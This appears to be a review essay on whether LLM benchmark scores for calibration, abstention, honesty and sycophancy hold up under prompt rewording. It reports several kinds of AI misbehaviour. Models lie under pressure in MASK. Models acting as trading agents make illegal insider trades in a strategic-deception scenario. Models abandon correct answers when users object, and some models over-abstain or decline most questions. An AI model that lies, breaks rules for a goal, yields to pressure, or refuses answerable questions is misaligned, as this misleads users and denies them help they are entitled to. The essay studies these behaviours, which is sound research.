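Model rankings were about equally consistent whether based on accuracy or abstention. Pan and colleagues measured how well the rankings agreed across eight settings, the four SimpleQA prompts and four other sets of questions, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was 0.87 for overall accuracy, 0.86 for the abstention rate and only 0.47 for the Refusal Index. However, the Refusal Index was the steadiest score across the four prompts in four of the five models; in Qwen3-235B, attempted accuracy was slightly steadier. The index also ranked models more consistently than the other scores once the researchers had statistically removed the influence of accuracy and abstention. Without that adjustment, it was the least dependable of the three for finding which model comes first.

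A steady score can also be a low one. Across the 16 models in the study, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for the two Claude models. GPT-4.1 got 34 percent of the questions right and had an index of 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 had an index of 0.52 but got 9 percent right, mostly because it declined to answer 85 percent of the questions.

### Five prompts on the same questions

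*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compares accuracy and confidence under prompts that put less deliberate pressure on models to be cautious. The study tested small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 500 questions from each of five sets, using five versions of each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, one version was a plain request, one put the instruction first, one added three worked examples, one dropped the instruction and ended with "The answer is:", and one asked for step-by-step reasoning. None invited the model to abstain, so the study compares accuracy with calibration only.

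Leaving out the request for reasoning, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was often large.

| Question set | Median gap, 10 models | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (positive or negative reviews) | 28 points | 3 to 92 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 19 points | 1 to 54 |
| AG News (topics of news items) | 46 points | 24 to 75 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 10 points | 5 to 57 |
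| MMLU-Pro (harder questions, up to ten options) | 11 points | 1 to 26 |

Scoring errors may account for some of these gaps, and such errors can be large. The fifth version of the prompt included a request for reasoning, so models began their replies with words such as "Let" or "First", but the software looked for the answer in the first character. On ARC-Challenge, the average accuracy of the five main models appeared to fall from 79.6 percent under the other prompts to 14.2 percent. Each model lost 72 to 88 percent of its score, and all five fell below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

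Karmakar and Chatterjee recovered the answers in two ways. Searching the existing replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised average accuracy to 75.5 percent. Adding "Final answer:" to each reply and having the model complete it with one letter raised average accuracy to 80.8 percent. The reasoning prompt therefore did little or no harm to the models' answers.

A grading error like this would also distort a calibration score. If a model stated a confidence of 0.90 for every answer and was right 80.8 percent of the time, its ECE would be about 0.09. With the faulty grades, the same answers and confidences would give an ECE of 0.76. A tester could wrongly conclude that reasoning had made the model far more overconfident.

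The researchers left the reasoning prompt out of their accuracy gaps for this reason, but they did not rescore the other four prompts. The 92-point gap on SST-2 comes from a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its worst accuracy must have been 8 percent or less, on a task where guessing between the two possible answers gives about 50 percent. A model would have to know the answers to score that low on purpose, so a mismatch between its replies and the scoring is much more likely. The gaps are better read as upper limits on how much the answers changed.

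A small gap can also be misread as evidence that a model is robust to prompt wording. SmolLM2's accuracy on MNLI varied by less than one point, but a model that gave every sentence pair the same label would show no variation.

### How much calibration moved

The paper does not report a matching gap for ECE across the prompts, but it does report how much ECE depends on the way the tester turns token probabilities into a confidence. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the letter B, 0.05 to the other letters combined and 0.65 to words such as "The". Its raw confidence in B is 0.30. If the tester counts only the letters, the confidence is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, question set and prompt, and the two values differed by 0.149 on average. Mistral-7B's ECE on SST-2 was 0.891 with raw confidence and 0.066 with the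 other method.

The two methods' ECE scores differed by an average of 0.085 when the instruction came first and 0.247 with worked examples, for the same models and questions. The gap grew by 0.162, so ECE under at least one method must have changed by at least half that, 0.081, on average between these two prompts. The five main models' accuracy varied by an average of 22 points across four prompts. But that is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, while the ECE figure is a minimum change between two prompts, so we can't tell from these figures which score moved more.

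Stated confidence on MMLU-Pro allows a somewhat better comparison. The five main models got between 16 and 29 percent of these questions right, but their average confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Because the models were so overconfident, ECE is almost exactly average confidence minus accuracy, so a one-point rise in accuracy lowers ECE by about one point if confidence stays the same.

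Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models for their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1 and as a percentage. In four of the five models, switching between these formats changed average overconfidence less than switching among the four answer prompts changed accuracy. In Qwen-2.5-7B, overconfidence changed by 2.5 points and accuracy by 18.8. In Gemma-3-4B, overconfidence changed by 1.4 points and accuracy by 15.6. In Llama-3.2-3B, overconfidence changed more than accuracy, falling from 60 to 32 points, but the lower figure comes from a single answer prompt.

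The comparison is biased toward making confidence look steady, for two reasons. First, the gap between the best and worst of four prompts is on average about 1.8 times the gap between two, even if all the prompts come from the same distribution. This alone makes the results for Phi-4-mini, 9.2 and 10.6 points, inconclusive. Second, the overconfidence figures are averages over up to three answer prompts, which removes some of their variation. The large differences in Qwen and Gemma would probably remain after correcting for both, so in these two models accuracy seems to have changed more with prompt wording than overconfidence did.

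### Confidence that the software could not read

Another part of the same study shows a much larger effect. To calculate the calibration of stated confidence, the tester first has to find a number in the model's reply. The table gives the share of Mistral-7B's replies in which the software found one. The request for a decimal stayed the same, and only the earlier prompt, which asked for the answer, changed.

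| Question set | Plain request | Instruction first | Worked examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| MNLI | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| AG News | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 20.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, Mistral's accuracy varied by 1.4 points across these prompts, while the share of readable confidences varied by 71 points. The larger variation came from failures to follow the requested format and is not evidence that the model's estimate of its own knowledge changed. Under the plain request, asking for a percentage instead raised the readable share on ARC-Challenge from 20.6 to 77.6 percent.

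Missing confidences can bias the calibration score. If a model gives a readable confidence mainly on questions it finds easy, ECE mostly reflects those questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore left out any combination in which fewer than 80 percent of the confidences were readable. This keeps bad estimates out of the averages, but it also removes the prompts that disrupted the models most, so the remaining results will tend to look steadier than the full set.

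### The same comparison in image models

Researchers who study image classifiers make the strongest claim that calibration depends on wording even when accuracy does not. In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP, a model that compares an image with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", converts the similarities into probabilities, and chooses the closest text as the label. They tried 80 templates for these texts and found that some with similar accuracy had quite different calibration errors.

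CLIP's probability calculation shows how this can happen. The model divides the similarities by 0.01 before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have similarities of 0.25 and 0.24, the first gets a probability of 73 percent. If a new template widens the gap to 0.02, the first label still wins, but its probability rises to 88 percent. A template can therefore raise or lower confidence on many images without changing the chosen labels. Yoon and colleagues found that templates that spread the label texts further apart tended to have lower calibration error, with correlations averaging −0.70 and −0.76 for two versions of CLIP.

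Changing the template from "an example of" to "a photo of the cool" raised one CLIP version's accuracy on a set of everyday objects from 80.3 to 80.9 percent and lowered its ECE from 7.9 to 4.8 points. Calibration clearly moved more than accuracy here, but this is one of 11 image sets, and the full results for these two templates give a different impression.

| Version of CLIP | Average change in accuracy | Average change in ECE |
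|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.4 points | 1.5 points |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |

For these two templates, wording affected calibration more than accuracy only in relative terms. ECE moved by roughly 26 to 30 percent of its usual level, compared with about 3 percent for accuracy, because ECE was only about 5 points to begin with. In points, ECE moved about as much as accuracy in one version and less in the other.

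The choice of templates also affects the comparison. When Yoon and colleagues examined the link with text spread, they kept only templates whose accuracy was within 3 percent of the best one. This is a sensible way to isolate calibration, but it limits how much accuracy can vary without placing the same limit on ECE. Some of the 80 templates, such as "a tattoo of a", "a plushie" and "a blurry photo of a", also describe different kinds of image rather than paraphrasing one another.

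*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of medical images, is weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest. It used seven templates as starting points for further training of a model that grades eye disease, and concluded that calibration is highly sensitive to the choice of template. But its main measure is how much each template's ECE varied between sets of images, and a template's ECE could vary widely while its average stayed the same as the others'. The further training could also have changed the effect of the original wording.

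### How much change to expect from noise

Sharifdeen and colleagues also repeated the training with three random seeds, keeping everything else the same. The standard deviation of ECE across seeds ranged from 0.25 to 2.49 points, depending on the model, and was 1.45 points for the kind of model used in the template test. When a model needs training, a difference of a point or two between wordings may therefore be no larger than the difference between two seeds with the same wording.

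Random error makes accuracy too high about as often as too low, but it almost always raises ECE, because ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and ignores their direction. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 500 answers, spread evenly over ten confidence bins, chance alone would produce an average ECE of about 0.045. If a stricter prompt leads the model to answer only 250 questions, with the same even spread, that average rises to about 0.063. Calibration would appear to have worsened, even though the model was still perfectly calibrated.

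The Refusal Index is also noisy. Pan and colleagues estimate that it needs about 25 percent more questions than attempted accuracy to reach the same relative precision. Even with the thousands of questions in SimpleQA, the 95 percent interval for Qwen3-32B ran from 0.28 to 0.40. A prompt effect of 0.05 would be hard to distinguish from no effect, so the index may look stable partly because the test could not detect small changes.

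Repeating each prompt would give all of these scores a common reference. If accuracy usually differs by 1 point between identical runs and by 3 points between wordings, while ECE differs by 2 points in both cases, the wording has a visible effect only on accuracy. For models that always give the same reply to a prompt, a tester can instead resample the questions many times and see how much each difference between prompts varies.

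## Whether tests of lying and yielding to pressure show the same pattern

Tests of lying deliberately put a model under pressure, so if two pressure prompts give different results, the cause could be the amount of pressure or only the wording. Tests of yielding, in which a user disputes an answer or asks for approval, have the same problem. Most of these studies also don't measure accuracy under the same rewordings, so they can show that wording affects a score, but not that it affects the score more than it affects accuracy.

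### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Ren and colleagues built MASK from 1,500 scenarios, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. People wrote the pressure prompts, in which honesty conflicts with some other goal. To find out what the model believes, the tester asks about the fact three times without pressure and, for yes-or-no facts, adds two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, the tester records "no belief" and doesn't count anything the model says under pressure as a lie.

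Among 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

MASK's honesty score is 100 percent minus the share of lies, so evasive or confused models can score well. Llama-3.2-1B has the best score in the full results because it lied in only 13.1 percent of scenarios, but it also has the lowest share of plainly honest replies, 13.9 percent. In the remaining 73 percent, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead describes the score as the proportion of honest responses, and gives 88.3 percent for gpt-oss-120b and around 45 percent for most other models. Comparing these figures with the 2025 scores would require knowing how each study counted evasions.

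Both halves of the test depend on wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the neutral questions, and different questions could produce more or fewer consistent answers. If a model has consistent beliefs about 800 of 1,000 facts and contradicts 400 of them under pressure, its honesty score is 60 percent. If reworded neutral questions produce consistent answers about only 700 facts, and the model contradicts 350 of those, the score rises to 65 percent, although the model's replies under pressure are the same. Ren and colleagues also calculate a version that leaves out facts about which the model has no consistent belief, and that score stays at 50 percent in this example.

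The wording of the pressure prompt also affects the honesty score. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the score by 12.2 percent in Llama-2-7B and 8.8 percent in Llama-2-13B. This is a policy change, so a tester would want the score to rise. The instruction could not have changed accuracy, which is measured only on the neutral questions. If a tester rewords only the pressure prompts, any change in honesty will therefore be larger than the change in accuracy because of how the test is designed.

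The same pressure prompt can produce different results each time it is run. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of scenarios when each was run once, and lied at least once in 63.0 percent when each was run ten times. A tester who compares two wordings with one reply each will therefore find some differences even if the wording has no effect.

### Rewordings that should not matter

In mid-2026, a few researchers spent five days testing how much phrasing changes such scores. They took two prompts from MASK, two from a test of whether models try to persuade users, and three from their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce 26 kinds of variation, from typos and layout to tone and framing, and tested 14 models.

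To allow for noise, they ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original prompt did. The same was true of most models in MASK and the persuasion test, but less clearly. Many scores were already close to the top or bottom of the scale, which left little room for change in one direction. The researchers had expected larger models' scores to vary less and deeper rewordings to change scores more, but found no clear trend for either.

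One change, presenting a situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy, especially in less capable models. But this changes more than the surface wording. Ren and colleagues kept obviously fictional scenarios out of MASK because a false statement in fiction may not be a real attempt to deceive.

Two or three base prompts can show that rewording sometimes changes a result, but not how often or by how much across a whole benchmark. Testing 14 models doesn't solve this, because they all answered the same few prompts. Four replies are also too few to measure a rate well. If a model lies half the time, the standard error of its measured lying rate is 25 percentage points with four replies and 11 with 20. Unless the comparison with repeated runs allowed for this difference, it would exaggerate the effect of rewording.

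Another experiment varied a single scenario more thoroughly. A model acts as a trading agent for a firm facing bankruptcy, receives a tip about an unannounced merger, and can trade on it illegally. The researchers wrote 36 variants of the scenario, changing names, formatting or sentence structure, or rewriting it completely, and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b never made the illegal trade. The other four models' behavior varied greatly with the wording, and three of them went from never making the trade under one variant to making it in 70 to 88 percent of runs under another.

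Llama-3.3-70B made the trade in 43.0 percent of runs when its firm was called "Meridian Partners" and in 88.3 percent when it was called "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs for each name, the 45-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The firm's name is purely a surface detail, but some of the full rewrites also changed the situation. One added that the announcement would come "tomorrow" and raised the loss on the stock from 7 to 8 percent.

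This experiment measures rule-breaking rather than honesty, because it counted illegal trades but not lies about them. Its scenario comes from a 2024 study of strategic deception by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. The experiment also has no accuracy score for comparison, but it shows that a surface change can move a measure of behavior by tens of points.

### How the user phrases the challenge

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. They then challenged every answer in two separate conversations, one with "Are you sure?" and the other with "You are wrong!"

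| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 lost half its correct answers after the mild question but far fewer after the flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more after the contradiction than after the question, so which model appears to yield more depends on the phrase used.

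Saadat and Nemzer used accuracy to measure yielding, so there is no separate honesty score to compare with it. They marked each second reply as correct or incorrect, so a model that withdrew its answer without giving another would count as wrong. They also did not include a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, to show how many answers would have changed without pressure.

They asked for confidence in a third conversation, without a challenge, so the results can't show whether a challenge lowers confidence. Their calibration score adds the stated confidence, from 1 to 100, for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13,795, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones would have scored 13,800 by always stating 100.

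The content of an objection can matter more than its timing. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, reported more yielding when a user objects before the model answers than afterward. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the milder versions only the early objection named an alternative answer. When they named one in the late objection too, the share of replies that matched it rose by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points in five tests of small models. Part of this rise may come from the measure itself, because a model can match an unnamed answer only by chance. When both objections named an answer, the late one produced more yielding in three of the five tests, the reverse of SycEval's finding.

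Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction on reply format from the objection to the question. When its wording stayed the same, yielding fell by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly changed in Qwen3-4B. In a multiple-choice test, where the wording also changed slightly, the move raised yielding by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B on the same 36 questions.

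Social cues have more predictable effects. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models personal dilemmas and doubtful opinions, each in eight versions. The models often sided with the user more when the user asked for reassurance or showed signs of distress, and tended to do so less when instructed to judge independently. The study's sensitivity score is the share of version pairs with different outcomes, and it treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. A model that sides with the user in every version except the one with the instruction differs in 7 of 28 pairs and scores 0.25. A model that ignores the instruction and always sides with the user scores 0, the most stable score possible.

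### Accuracy under the same wordings

Two studies allow some comparison with accuracy. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. It counts an answer as true if it avoids a false claim, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "No comment". It therefore also reports the share of answers that are both true and informative, which is closer to overall accuracy.

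| Prompt given to GPT-3 | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Trivia examples (the default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| No added text | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two people | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 58.1% | 21.4% |

Compared with the default, the cautious prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers but raised the share that were both true and informative by only 3.2 percentage points. True but uninformative answers rose from 2.2 to 36.7 percent. The prompt had mostly made GPT-3 say less, though the share of true answers alone might have suggested that GPT-3 had become much better at avoiding misconceptions. Paraphrasing the questions changed the truth scores little.

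In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave each of four open models questions it had previously got wrong and put its own wrong answer back into the conversation. In one version, the model appeared to have stated the answer confidently. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The researchers also supplied passages that either contained the right answer or were merely on the same topic. The table shows changes, in percentage points, from conversations without the wrong answer.

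| Model | Abstention without the answer in the text: confident turn | Same: insistent user | Accuracy with the answer in the text: confident turn | Same: insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −31.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.7 | +21.1 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Gemma's lower abstention rate was not an improvement. It had abstained on 383 questions when the passages lacked the right answer and the conversation did not include the wrong one. After a turn that confidently stated the wrong answer, Gemma repeated it on 160 of these questions and gave a different wrong answer on 31.

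Pagadala and colleagues warn that the insistent version changed both the speaker and the wording. It also asked for confirmation, and a reply that the model could not confirm the claim would count as abstaining. The 41.3-point rise in gpt-oss may therefore reflect that request as much as the user's pressure. In separate search runs, they attributed the same hedged guess to either speaker. Qwen3.5 repeated the wrong answer 7 points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron did so 7 points less often, so the speaker alone had no consistent effect.

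The table's abstention and accuracy figures come from different conditions, so they can't be compared directly, although abstention appears more sensitive than accuracy for three of the models. Accuracy could hardly fall when the passages lacked the answer, because it was already near zero, and the models seldom had reason to abstain when the passages contained it. The fairest comparison is within one condition. With the answer in the text, the insistent user lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9 to 82.4 percent and raised its abstention rate from 0.4 to 8.3 percent. Accuracy changed more in percentage points, while abstention changed more in log-odds (3.1 against 1.4), but the log-odds change for abstention is imprecise because the starting rate of 0.4 percent represents only two replies. Nemotron lost up to 32.9 points of accuracy and almost never abstained under any wording, so almost all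 of that loss came from wrong answers.

Scoring errors can also look like yielding. In a side test, a small model gave 400 replies without a wrong answer in the conversation and 400 with one. All 800 were correct, but the scoring software marked only 154 correct in the first condition and none in the second. Many replies ended with a source marker that the prompt had requested, and the software treated the marker as part of the answer.

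## What it takes to say that a model knows what it does not know

The statement that a model "knows what it doesn't know" combines four claims: the model has information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, it can report that information, it uses the information to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and it does all this under any reasonable wording of the prompt. Some of these claims can be true of a model without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

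| Claim about the model | Measurement that would support it | Measurement that would not |
|---|---|---|
| It carries information about its likely errors | A score read from the model, such as token confidence, ranks right answers above wrong ones on new questions (high AUROC) | A low ECE, which constant confidence can produce |
| It can report the information | Its stated confidence, or its reply when asked whether its answer is right, also has a high AUROC | The success of a classifier that researchers train on its internal activity |
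| It acts on the information | It mostly declines questions that it gets wrong when it has to answer (high *d′* or Refusal Index) | A high abstention rate |
| It does so under any reasonable wording | It declines mostly the same questions after a surface change | The same average score under each prompt |

A model that does well on one measurement may do poorly on another. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence affects abstention, yet GPT-4o declined questions far less selectively than it could have by using its token confidence. The small models Moon tested failed to follow stated thresholds, although their P(True) could be used to pick out questions worth answering.

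Averages are a poor test of whether a model's self-knowledge stays the same when the prompt is reworded. Suppose a model declines 100 of 1,000 questions under each of two prompts, and each time would have got 70 of the 100 wrong. The abstention rate and the share of justified abstentions are the same for both prompts, even if only 20 of the declined questions are the same.

### The 2022 study behind the phrase

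*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to answers were a poor guide to how often the answers were right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better results for Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most of its tests used base models.

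Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which the model answered with just a letter. In this format, the largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, even on difficult sets such as LogiQA. Calibration was worse when the options had no letters and the model had to write out its choice. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a written answer has many equivalent forms, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split among them. Kim and Kang's results for token confidence after a bare question probably have a similar cause.

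Lettered options only require a model to compare the answers given. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" to test whether a model could also recognize that none of the answers was right. Accuracy and calibration both fell because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. Ling and colleagues found that newer models chose "Unknown" too often on logic problems. The two options have different meanings, but both results show that models can be biased toward or against an added option.

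Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The largest model was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing tests, except that it was overconfident near 0 and 1. Judging its own answers was harder, and without worked examples P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. Worked examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly changed how the model used the scale and had less effect on how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. With examples, answers the model rated above 50 percent were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

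These results are good evidence that large base models carry information about their errors and can report it in a suitable format, but weaker evidence that this ability survives rewording. Kadavath and colleagues write that their prompt with six worked examples "was simply the first prompt we tried", and they did not test paraphrases of it. The format changes they did test affected calibration considerably.

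### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

The same study introduced P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and recorded the share that were right. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict this share from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, for example, the target was 67 percent.

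The table shows how well P(IK) worked for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
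| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

A model that always gave a probability of 50 percent would get a Brier score of 0.25. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) did much worse than this on the last-word task, because it was low for nearly every question. On arithmetic, P(IK) ranked the questions very well, but its Brier score shows that the probabilities were still well off. Information about likely errors therefore carried over to new tasks more reliably than calibration did.

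P(IK) could be high simply because a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On trivia questions that only one of them got right, each model's P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. They also trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A predicted B's successes less well than B did, at 0.846 against 0.872. P(IK) apparently measured mostly general difficulty, with a small part specific to the model. Recognizing hard questions helps a model decide when to abstain, but it is a weaker ability than "self-knowledge" suggests.

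A test of wording must exclude changes that give the model relevant information, because those should change P(IK). For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

### Verdicts that change when the options move

*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small changes to the prompt alter conclusions about what a model knows. The study used open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and six methods of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One method compares the model's token confidence with a threshold, another does the same with its stated confidence, and a third trains a classifier on the model's internal activity. The other three ask the model whether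 its answer is right, ask whether it needs more information, or add "none of the above" to the options.

The researchers applied each method to 1,000 questions from MMLU. They then repeated the test after adding spaces or typos, shuffling the options, or including a worked example. Shuffling had the largest effect of the changes that added no example. In the three models with full results, it left between 61 and 97 percent of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model and the method. (The figure of around 40 percent in the paper's abstract comes from a stricter score, which combines the overlap between the lists of accepted questions with the overlap between the lists of declined ones.)

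Some of the high percentages are only slightly above what chance would produce. With "none of the above", 93 percent of verdicts on Mistral-7B stayed the same. But the published overlaps imply that Mistral chose this option on only about 6 percent of questions, and choosing a new 6 percent at random each time would have left 89 percent of verdicts unchanged. Asking Mistral whether its own answer was right, a method based on Kadavath and colleagues' work, gave the same verdict on 63 percent of questions. Mistral rejected about half of its answers each time, so chance would give 50 percent.

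Zhao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the methods, not the models, but their results don't clearly separate the two, because shuffling also changed the models' answers. A new answer may have a different chance of being right, so the method can be correct to change its verdict. Among the questions that the token-confidence method accepted both times, Mistral gave the same answer to only 66 percent. For OLMo-2-7B, the share was 10 to 26 percent, while random choice among four options would give about 25 percent, so some of these figures may come from errors in tracking the shuffled options.

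Badly chosen thresholds also caused some of the instability. The procedure for setting them sometimes produced 0.98, which rejects almost everything, or 0.01, which accepts almost everything. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, replacing such extremes with 0.5 raised the post-shuffling overlap score for stated confidence from 0.05 to 0.48.

Thresholds probably also explain why, for Mistral on HellaSwag, the study's methods based on stated confidence and "none of the above" agreed on only 7 percent of questions, compared with 54 percent on MMLU. Two unrelated methods that each rejected half of the answers would agree about half the time. Agreement of 7 percent suggests that one method rejected nearly everything and the other almost nothing. It doesn't show that the methods contain opposite information about what Mistral knows. Setting both to reject the same number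 of answers would have allowed a fairer comparison.

The study's evidence that average scores can hide the effects of wording is more convincing. Researchers often use Abstain F1, which combines the share of rejected answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that the method rejects. For Mistral's judgments of its own answers on MMLU, this score was 0.50 with both the original and the altered prompts, even though shuffling changed 37 percent of the verdicts.

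### Unanswerable questions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AbstentionBench* that models have a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. One unanswerable question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. A model counts as abstaining if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

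Most of these questions test whether a model notices a problem with the question, and few test whether it notices a gap in its own knowledge. The dog's dose, for example, depends on its weight no matter how much the model knows about medicine. A model could score perfectly on such questions and still make up an answer when it doesn't know a fact, such as who won an obscure award.

The finding that training models to reason reduces abstention comes from two open models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each with the ordinary chat model it was built from. The reasoning versions' abstention recall was 24 percent lower on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left recall unchanged or lower. For OpenAI's o1, more reasoning had mixed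 effects. The drop in abstention is therefore well supported for these two 2025 models but may not apply to reasoning models in general.

The models' written reasoning counts against the broader conclusion. It expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers, which were often definite. If those doubts were genuine, the models had the relevant information and could express it, but didn't use it in their final answers. However, the doubts may be partly a habit, since s1.1's training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. Counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions also produced more false alarms.

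The effect of a system prompt is harder to reconcile with a fundamental inability. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt to describe the situations in which a model should not answer directly, recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. For example, a model might abstain on 500 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 56 of 1,000 answerable ones without the prompt, and on 700 and 78 with it. Precision would be 90 percent in both cases, while *d′* would rise from 1.6 to 1.9. If the extra abstentions had been spread at random over the remaining questions, precision would have dropped to about 74 percent.

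A prompt can have this effect only if the model can already tell many unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or can once it knows what to look for. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the prompt is unlikely to fix the underlying problem. They may be right about the questions models still missed, but their results mostly show that models don't abstain enough by default. They tested only one such system prompt, so the results can't show how much the improvement depends on its wording.

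### Evidence from inside models

A model's internal activity can show whether information about its errors persists when a change of prompt alters its answers. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors on facts that a model knows. It counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly in all six attempts after three worked examples. It then asked the same questions after other introductions, such as a persona, an ordinary request for help or an instruction to be truthful.

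The three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got 3 to 14 percent of the known facts wrong under the new prompts. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but changed to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses. The introductions may not be the only cause of these errors, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of three.

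Depending on the model and the measure of certainty, 9 to 43 percent of the errors on known facts were highly certain, meaning that their certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Some errors will exceed such a threshold unless the separation is perfect, so this percentage partly reflects how much right and wrong answers overlap in certainty. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the results imply that about 4 percent of known facts led to a highly certain error. Abstaining when confidence is low would not prevent these errors, even though the model can answer correctly under another prompt.

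*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found similar rates of 10 to 40 percent. It also suggests that chat training makes a model's certainty less useful for spotting errors. In one test, about 20 percent of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 percent of the chat version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

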